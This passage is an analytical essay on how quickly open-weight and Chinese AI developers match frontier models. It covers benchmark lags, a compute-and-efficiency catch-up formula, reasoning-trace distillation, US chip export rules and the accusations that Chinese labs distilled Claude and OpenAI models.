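DeepSeek released R1 before xAI and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's best-funded closed rivals, had released any reasoning model. Google had already released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024, 98 days after o1-preview. It scored 42.8% on the original WeirdML tasks, 6 points below o1-preview. xAI followed with its Grok 3 models in February 2025, about 160 days after o1-preview, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, after 165 days.

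Rivals found it easier to release a reasoning model than to beat o1. Epoch AI found that o1 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a little over three months, the longest lead of any model except GPT-4, which led for roughly a year. Google probably ended o1's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public on 25 March 2025, 98 days after the December version of o1.

Anthropic took longer. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show when Anthropic and open developers first equalled or passed four of OpenAI's models:

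| OpenAI model | First Anthropic model to match it | Lag | First open-weight model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Claude Opus 4 | 5.5 months | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 7.6 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.3 months | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 months | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 months | Kimi K3 | 7.5 months |

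Anthropic matched the first three models only about two months before open developers did. The gap widened with GPT-5.2 Pro, which Anthropic matched in under two months, while open developers took more than seven. Much of the apparent lag between open and closed models in 2025 was therefore OpenAI's lead over nearly all other developers.

These lags use the strict rule for a match. If a model could score up to one point lower and still count as a match, Anthropic would have matched o1 in 2.7 months (with Claude 3.7 Sonnet), o3 in 5.5 months and GPT-5 in 3.6 months. The May update of R1 would also have matched o1, after 5.7 months.

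The lead has since changed more often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI after 23 days. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. On the rankings in Epoch AI's *Models*, OpenAI passed Fable 5 86 days later, on 3 September. Anthropic had released a model better than Fable 5 two days earlier, but OpenAI's new model beat that one as well, by 166 points to 164.

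Well-funded companies that keep their weights private can still fall behind. xAI matched o3 with Grok 4 in July 2025, less than three months after o3's release. But its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scores 148.9, below GPT-5 from the previous August. Three days after Grok 4.3 Beta came out, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.4.

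## Whether post-training methods spread faster than pretraining scale

Followers have usually copied post-training methods faster than they have matched pretraining scale, especially when the methods were cheap to run. Open developers needed 23 months to match GPT-3, mostly because the training run was so expensive, even though OpenAI had published the model's design and training settings. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in a little over four months, although OpenAI kept o1's method secret.

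Many more developers were trying to catch up by 2024, so DeepSeek's releases make a fairer comparison. DeepSeek V3, which was trained with very little reinforcement learning, came out 7.5 months after GPT-4o. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. On the SemiAnalysis tests, however, matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, longer than the gap between GPT-4o and V3.

R1's uneven scores are better evidence that reasoning ability spread faster than the knowledge that comes from a very large pretraining run. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but scored lower on questions about obscure facts, which depend mainly on pretraining. DeepSeek reported a similar weakness in V3.2 almost a year later.

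### Knowledge, compute and training tasks

A follower needs both know-how and computing power to match a new model. Know-how spreads through papers and hiring. It also spreads when a developer shows that a method works, because rivals then know where to put their effort. However much a follower knows, it still has to buy or rent computing power.

The case for faster spread is that post-training is mostly know-how, which was close to true of o1. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 far outperformed GPT-4o because of a major new algorithm, without much more training compute. Any company that understood the method and already had a good pretrained model could use it immediately.

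Some know-how is more useful to developers with more chips. An earlier study estimated that ten years of improvements made training language models 22,000 times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain could be only 20-fold at a very small scale, around 10¹⁶ operations. Developers trying to catch the leader work at a much larger scale. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 22,000-fold at GPT-4's level, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets about half the leader's efficiency gain.

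Post-training also needs practice tasks, which take work to produce. DeepSeek used about 85,000 for V3.2's agentic training, including roughly 25,000 coding tasks and 50,000 search tasks. To make the coding tasks, it mined GitHub for reported bugs with known fixes and had a model set up the software for each one. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company kept a task only if the known fix made failing tests pass without breaking any others. It also invented tasks from scratch and kept those that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

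A rival can read about this procedure in an afternoon but needs a lot of compute to carry it out. The same may be true of other progress in training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most efficiency gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows how compute and know-how combine. Suppose the leader releases a model today and a follower has 1/r of the leader's training compute. The follower also has an efficiency multiplier m, so each unit of its compute does the work of m units of the leader's, perhaps because it trains on the leader's outputs. Each year the follower's compute grows g-fold and training methods become a times as efficient. After t years, the follower's effective compute, as a share of what the leader used, is:

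(m ÷ r) × (g × a)^t

The follower catches up with today's model when this share reaches 1, which happens after:

t = ln(r ÷ m) ÷ ln(g × a) years

A reasonable starting value for r is 10, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu AI and MiniMax together. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so g is 5. The Epoch AI website gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

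Estimates of a vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6 and a full range of 1 to 50. It measures how capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, each of which shares one training recipe, then calculates how much of the frontier's progress the extra compute can't explain. The range is wide because the three families gave very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Running costs are only an indirect guide to training, but 3 is within the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

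| Yearly efficiency growth (a) | Lag with no multiplier (m = 1) | Lag with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 17.2 months | 9.0 months |
| 3 | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 6 | 8.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 50 | 5.0 months | 2.6 months |

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- The follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If it grows more slowly, r rises and each new lag is longer than the last.
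- Efficiency gains help small and large developers equally.
- Learning the method and running the training take no time.

Epoch AI measured an average lag in early 2026 of four months using a lenient definition of a match and six months using a strict one. If a is 6, the formula gives the same lags for m between 1.8 and 3.2. That range is plausible, but the agreement doesn't confirm the formula, because nobody has measured m and almost any lag can be matched by choosing a suitable value for it. If a training run took up three months of the lag, m would have to be between about 4 and 7.5.

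*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an estimate that doesn't require guessing m. It measures how fast the minimum compute needed to reach an existing score falls. This is closer to what a follower does, and the estimate may already include the benefit of learning from stronger models. With a at 60 and m at 1, the lag is 4.8 months, but the estimate depends partly on subjective weights.

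### Amodei's crossover point

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek had matched o1 quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and every company was still spending very little on it. Spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and several companies could afford that if they started from a strong pretrained model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and thought it would end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then to billions.

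He therefore considered V3 a more important achievement than R1. He thought that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older for much less money, and that R1 was probably very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3. He also thought V3's low cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly gains in efficiency.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the essay called for stricter controls on chip exports. But the argument is consistent with the formula. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and released o3 about four months after o1. The compute figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. That pace equals 1,000-fold growth a year. If *a* is 6, a follower that kept up this pace would close a tenfold gap in about three months. Once growth slows to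 fivefold a year, the same gap takes eight months to close.

In 2025, Epoch AI expected this slowdown within perhaps a year, because reasoning training would by then be as large as the biggest training runs overall. After that, no company could keep making reasoning training ten times larger every few months.

DeepSeek may also have had a smaller gap in chips than followers do now. Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. If r was 2.5 rather than 10, the formula gives a lag of about three months even without a boom in reinforcement learning. Amodei expected this gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

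Amodei predicted that the lag would grow, and on Epoch AI's index it more than doubled during 2025. It then fell when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Amodei also wrote that several companies would soon no longer be able to produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba have all continued to produce them, so he was wrong unless "good" means as good as the leader's.

### Post-training budgets since R1

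The few published figures suggest that, at least until the end of 2025, followers' post-training budgets rose much less steeply than they should have if Amodei was right about spending.

| Model | Compute for reasoning or post-training | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About $294,000 | About 6% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 chip-hours, or $280,000 at $2 an hour | Under 1% |
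| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ operations | Under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Probably more than $500,000 | Over 10% |

The dollar figure for V3.2 assumes that its pretraining cost at least as much as V3's, which Erdil put at $5.3 million. "Over 10%" is only a minimum for post-training spending as a share of pretraining cost. Even if DeepSeek had spent as much on post-training as on pretraining, its post-training spending would have been about a twentieth of $100 million. Yet V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 in competition mathematics, though not on some agentic tests.

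DeepSeek also still seems to have been at a stage where gains took relatively little compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that performance had risen consistently with the reinforcement learning budget over the preceding months, and DeepSeek expected a larger budget to improve it further.

American companies publish much less, so the leaders may already be spending the hundreds of millions of dollars Amodei described without anyone outside knowing. If they are, the extra money has bought a fairly small lead in mathematics and perhaps a larger one in agentic work. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed a budget for Kimi K3.1 Pro either, but it released this further-trained version only 99 days after Kimi K3. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro came closer to the best closed models than R1 had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising post-training costs would keep followers from competing.

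Reinforcement learning is using more compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes on 512 AI processors. At that pace, 1,000 steps would take five weeks and use three times as many processor-hours as the final runs for R1-Zero and R1 together. DeepSeek says it trained V3.2 for thousands of steps. The paper's hardware and settings weren't DeepSeek's, so its timing gives only a rough idea of how much compute DeepSeek used.

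The same researchers built a smaller copy of V3.2 to find out why training runs fail, which cut the cost of each step 33-fold. Tools like this let a follower do much of its learning cheaply, but it still has to pay for the full-size run.

There is also some doubt about how much an advantage in reinforcement learning compute helps. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that letting a model think 100 times as long raised scores about as much as giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that the large early gains were possible only because companies had started from such a low base, and that continuing to scale up reinforcement learning would soon be impractical.

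If that ratio holds for smaller changes, a follower with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning compute could make up the difference by having its model reason for about three times as long. The version of V3.2 that reasons at greater length needed 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro to get nearly the same rating in programming contests. This suggests that followers may make up for some of their missing training compute by using more compute each time someone uses the model, though one example could easily be a coincidence, and the two models also differ in pretraining.

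### Cheap copies of R1-style training

Other developers soon reproduced R1's scores with much less computing power, but they didn't reproduce everything DeepSeek had done. Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, had only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. That is about 46,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Epoch AI calls Phi-4-reasoning's benchmark scores impressive and describes Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra as comparable to R1 and o1.

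Before the reinforcement learning, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from R1, so neither company had to get its model to discover long reasoning by trial and error. These models therefore show how cheaply a developer can reproduce reasoning once it has a good teacher model, but they provide little evidence about the cost of surpassing that teacher.

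Nvidia's model also shows how much a low-cost copy can depend on another company's pretraining. Its reinforcement learning used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's final runs for R1-Zero and R1. That was a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute because Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already trained at great expense. A developer without such a model would also have to do the pretraining.

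The cost of copying some agentic skills has continued to fall. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training an open research agent (a model that looks up information and writes reports) for about $1,700. An earlier open agent, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000 to train. The new agent matched DR Tulu's average score on three benchmarks after 140 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 1,900.

Further training on the same 9,000 examples then brought no improvement and sometimes made the agent worse. Doubling the number of examples raised the average again, from 68.3 to 69.4. In this case, the limit was the supply of training tasks rather than money. The benchmark comparison was with another open agent, so it can't show how close the method would bring a follower to the best closed agents.

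### Innovation and spillovers

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through know-how. He pointed out that a method narrows the gap in effective compute only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

Inventing better methods is one way to gain such an advantage. A shortage of chips pushes companies such as DeepSeek to look for savings and take risks, while a leader may prefer proven methods because a failed run would cost it much more. But companies also need chips to test ideas, and most of their compute goes to experiments. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of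 living. He thinks leaders are, if anything, likely to innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying the leaders' inventions seems more promising. Ho's main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, before the company had published the details. The team knew roughly how AlphaFold 2 worked but not its exact design. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute by Ho's rough estimate.

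Reasoning models may have spread even faster. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, working out the method took less than a tenth of that delay, and the rest went to building a product or to other priorities.

A company that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model. Ho assumes that a new run takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Post-training can be faster. DeepSeek's final runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days, because it had already pretrained V3. Pretraining runs are getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and thinks runs of more than about nine months rarely make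 economic sense.

Know-how also spreads from followers to leaders. Researchers move in both directions, and leading companies can read the papers that open developers publish. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use R1's efficiency gains to train more powerful models on their far larger stocks of chips. Open developers may share more know-how than they receive, since DeepSeek published its training recipe while OpenAI kept its own secret.

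Lambert says many Chinese companies build on their rivals' published work, which helps good methods become standard quickly. He thinks this is a large advantage over Silicon Valley, where researchers exchange secrets informally with friends at other companies.

Ho concludes that copying other labs' methods probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. He thinks distillation could help more, shrinking the gap severalfold but not closing it.

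This implies less about the lag than it may seem to. In the formula, a constant tenfold gap in compute produces a constant lag of several months. Know-how that helps both sides equally still shortens the lag, because it raises a, the yearly growth in efficiency. If sharing doubled a from 3 to 6, the lag would fall from 10.2 months to 8.1, even with the leader's compute advantage unchanged.

### Access to chips

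Money may limit followers more than know-how does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Cheryl Wu and Ho reported for Epoch AI in October that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

American export controls add a limit that Chinese developers can't easily overcome by spending more. They had partly avoided earlier controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop this.

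The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
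- Data centres already above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, except for customers with American headquarters.

The threshold is higher than the 512 chips that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, so the rule by itself wouldn't stop a follower from renting enough chips for a similar run. A leading pretraining run needs far more chips than the threshold, as do the largest reinforcement learning runs on agentic tasks. If the US enforces it well, the rule should therefore slow the spread of scale much more than the spread of methods.

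Recent events at Z.ai fit this expectation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a new model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets this smaller model perform as well as models with 2 or 3 trillion.

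However, GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The claim for GLM-5.4 also comes from Z.ai itself.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much losing chips would lengthen the lag. With r at 10, a at 6 and no multiplier, a follower whose compute grows fivefold a year is 8.1 months behind. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing, it would take 10.2 months to catch up with today's leader. With no growth, it would take 15.4 months. In both cases the next lag would be longer still, because the leader's compute would have kept growing at the old rate.

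Moonshot AI expects a large effect as well. The Business Times reported that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If its models were always two months behind the closed frontier at release, and no other open developer released anything better in between, going from six months to a year between releases would raise the average lag from five months to eight. Other developers would probably fill some of the longer gaps, but the other Chinese companies that rent chips abroad face the same rule.

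## Distilling reasoning traces, and hiding them

A developer that can't get enough chips can still pay for a leading model's outputs and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this. American security agencies now describe distillation as the core of Chinese developers' strategy, but several specialists think it explains much less of their progress than that description suggests.

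### What a trace adds to an answer

Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number. A model that trains on the problems and the numbers alone learns very little about how to find them. A trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning treats every one of them as something to imitate. The student model reads the question and the trace so far, predicts the next token, and training adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

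loss = −average over the trace of ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

Suppose the teacher wrote "wait" after a line of algebra and went back to check a sign, and the student had given that word a probability of 1%. The word adds 4.6 to the sum used to calculate the average. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds only 0.7. After many such examples, the student starts to check its own work.

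R1-Zero had to learn this habit by trial and error, from a single score on each of about 5.3 million attempts. Textbook solutions would have helped less because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, answers written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

A trace can be useful even if it ends in the wrong answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, although their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

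In its original, stricter sense, distillation also trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to the tokens it didn't produce. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't do this through an API, because it doesn't reveal enough of those probabilities. Followers have to train on the teacher's text instead.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

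DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples it had produced while training R1 to fine-tune several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes this as distillation in the strict sense, but Muennighoff and colleagues say DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning. If they are right, anyone with the same text could have trained the models the same way.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
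|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. Fine-tuning on traces was enough for the student to beat OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the same mathematics competition. In science, the student scored 11 points below o1-preview's 73.3%. Traces seem to transfer a way of working more easily than the knowledge a model gets from pretraining.

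Smaller student models learned less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's science score isn't far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Ho would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

### How few traces are enough

For s1, Muennighoff's team started with 59,029 questions and collected a Gemini trace for each. They threw out badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 covering 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

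They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it was about to stop, they kept it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30.

| Model with about 32 billion parameters | Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7% | 49.0% |
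| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | Alibaba's QwQ | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Training on 1,000 traces picked at random, or on the 1,000 longest, gave much worse AIME scores than training on the selected 1,000, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. A model is unlikely to learn competition mathematics from only 1,000 examples. Qwen probably picked up most of what it needed in pretraining and learned from the traces to reason with that knowledge at length.

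Later open projects have needed far more data. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that typical datasets for this stage contain around a million prompts. He also reports that the teams behind Ai2's Olmo models and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning traces, struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody expected. A follower might therefore gain little by switching to the newest closed model, or might do just as well with an open one.

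### How much computing power distillation saves

Ho roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving depends heavily on the test. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model 21 times its size. The smallest student to match Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in science had 7 billion parameters, making it less than five times smaller. These ratios may overstate the benefit of distillation, because both students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

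For broader abilities, Ho relies on two weaker pieces of evidence:

- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do clearly worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual recall.

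One measures text and the other parameters, and Ho says it isn't clear how either converts into compute.

Followers can get enough data for distillation. Ho calculates that the R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each). MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much text, though much of it may be less useful than reasoning traces.

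The formula for the catch-up lag shows what such a saving could be worth. If distillation multiplies the value of a follower's compute by m, it shortens the lag by ln(m) ÷ ln(g × a) years, where g is the yearly growth in compute and a is the yearly growth in efficiency. The size of the leader's compute advantage doesn't affect the result. With g at 5 and a at 6:

| Compute multiplier from distillation | Reduction in the lag |
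|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 3.9 months |
| 5 | 5.7 months |
| 10 | 8.1 months |

Epoch AI put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months under a lenient definition of a match and six under a strict one. If distillation had given followers a threefold saving, they would have been about 8 or 10 months behind without it. But Ho's best evidence comes from small models learning from much larger ones. A model like Kimi K3, with a huge pretraining run and extensive reinforcement learning of its own, may gain much less.

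### Learning from a teacher and learning from experience

In February 2026, Lambert thought open developers probably kept up in large part by constantly distilling the best closed models. But he thought distillation was becoming less relevant, because post-training now depended more on a model's own experience than on finding the smartest teacher model.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so a follower can't use a rival's. According to Interconnects, generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A follower still needs that compute, however many good traces it buys.

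Traces can make the stage work sooner. With DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing about accuracy from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems in a new field and makes 16 attempts at each. If every problem is equally hard, only 15% of the groups will contain a success. If fine-tuning on traces first raises the success rate to 10%, the share rises to 81%, and the model can learn from most problems.

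This is roughly where Lambert still expects distillation to help. His example is CritPt, the physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A follower could collect physics problems, get a leading model to solve them and fine-tune on the results. It would then have to spend a long time filtering more data and running reinforcement learning before its model was as good as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

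In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) also doesn't think Chinese developers would slow down much without outputs from leading models, though he considers them a "fantastic" way to start reasoning training. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, because the large ones have valuable data of their own.

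The strongest evidence on this side is R1-Zero, which came close to o1 in mathematics without any fine-tuning on traces.

However, followers can use a closed model to support reinforcement learning without copying its attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks, and DeepSeek using it to grade answers. Lambert agrees that tasks are often the hardest thing to obtain, but he thinks grading would bring only a small improvement and would be too expensive with a model like Claude Fable 5. If a shortage of good tasks holds followers back in agentic work, distillation could stay important after traces become less important.

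### The accusations against Chinese developers

In 2024, before R1 came out, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After the release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

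| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had replied publicly by the time it was published.

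When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This matters for the catch-up lag because a follower that learns from a model's outputs can start on the day of its release instead of waiting for someone to write a paper.

In Interconnects, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter for its next model. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. Even so, he didn't expect it to be easy to see any effect on how long Chinese developers take to match American models.

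The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefited. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's small share comes to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, close to the amount used to distill R1 into Qwen. MiniMax had almost 80% of the exchanges, but the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This comparison covers only exchanges with Claude, and the companies may have used other models more heavily.

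The US government took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House warning that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department had sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and that the Chinese embassy had denied the accusations.

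The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest claims in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They said it had significantly shortened development times.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than six months after R1 and over two months after R1's May update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also on the list, came out a month after the original R1. The agencies may have grouped later versions of DeepSeek's models under the same names, but the list can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1.

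There is a similar conflict over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. That would have been long enough to add some fine-tuning near the end, but not to base a new model on Fable's outputs. Earlier Claude models, which the agencies also list, are more plausible sources of training data.

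China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation over Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said American officials had no evidence and had ignored how little time separated Chinese and American releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that well-known American developers build products on Chinese open models, which differs from distillation and is usually permitted.

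According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Chinese officials took a softer line in private. In July they told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, without making firm commitments.

In the same report, a US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement of its effect.

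Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including academic papers and patents, and found that the practice is common and often quite open. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

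Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. If so, that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Chinese developers want credit for their own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. To measure distillation's effect on one model, a developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the rival's outputs, and publish both results.

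### How the leaders protect their outputs

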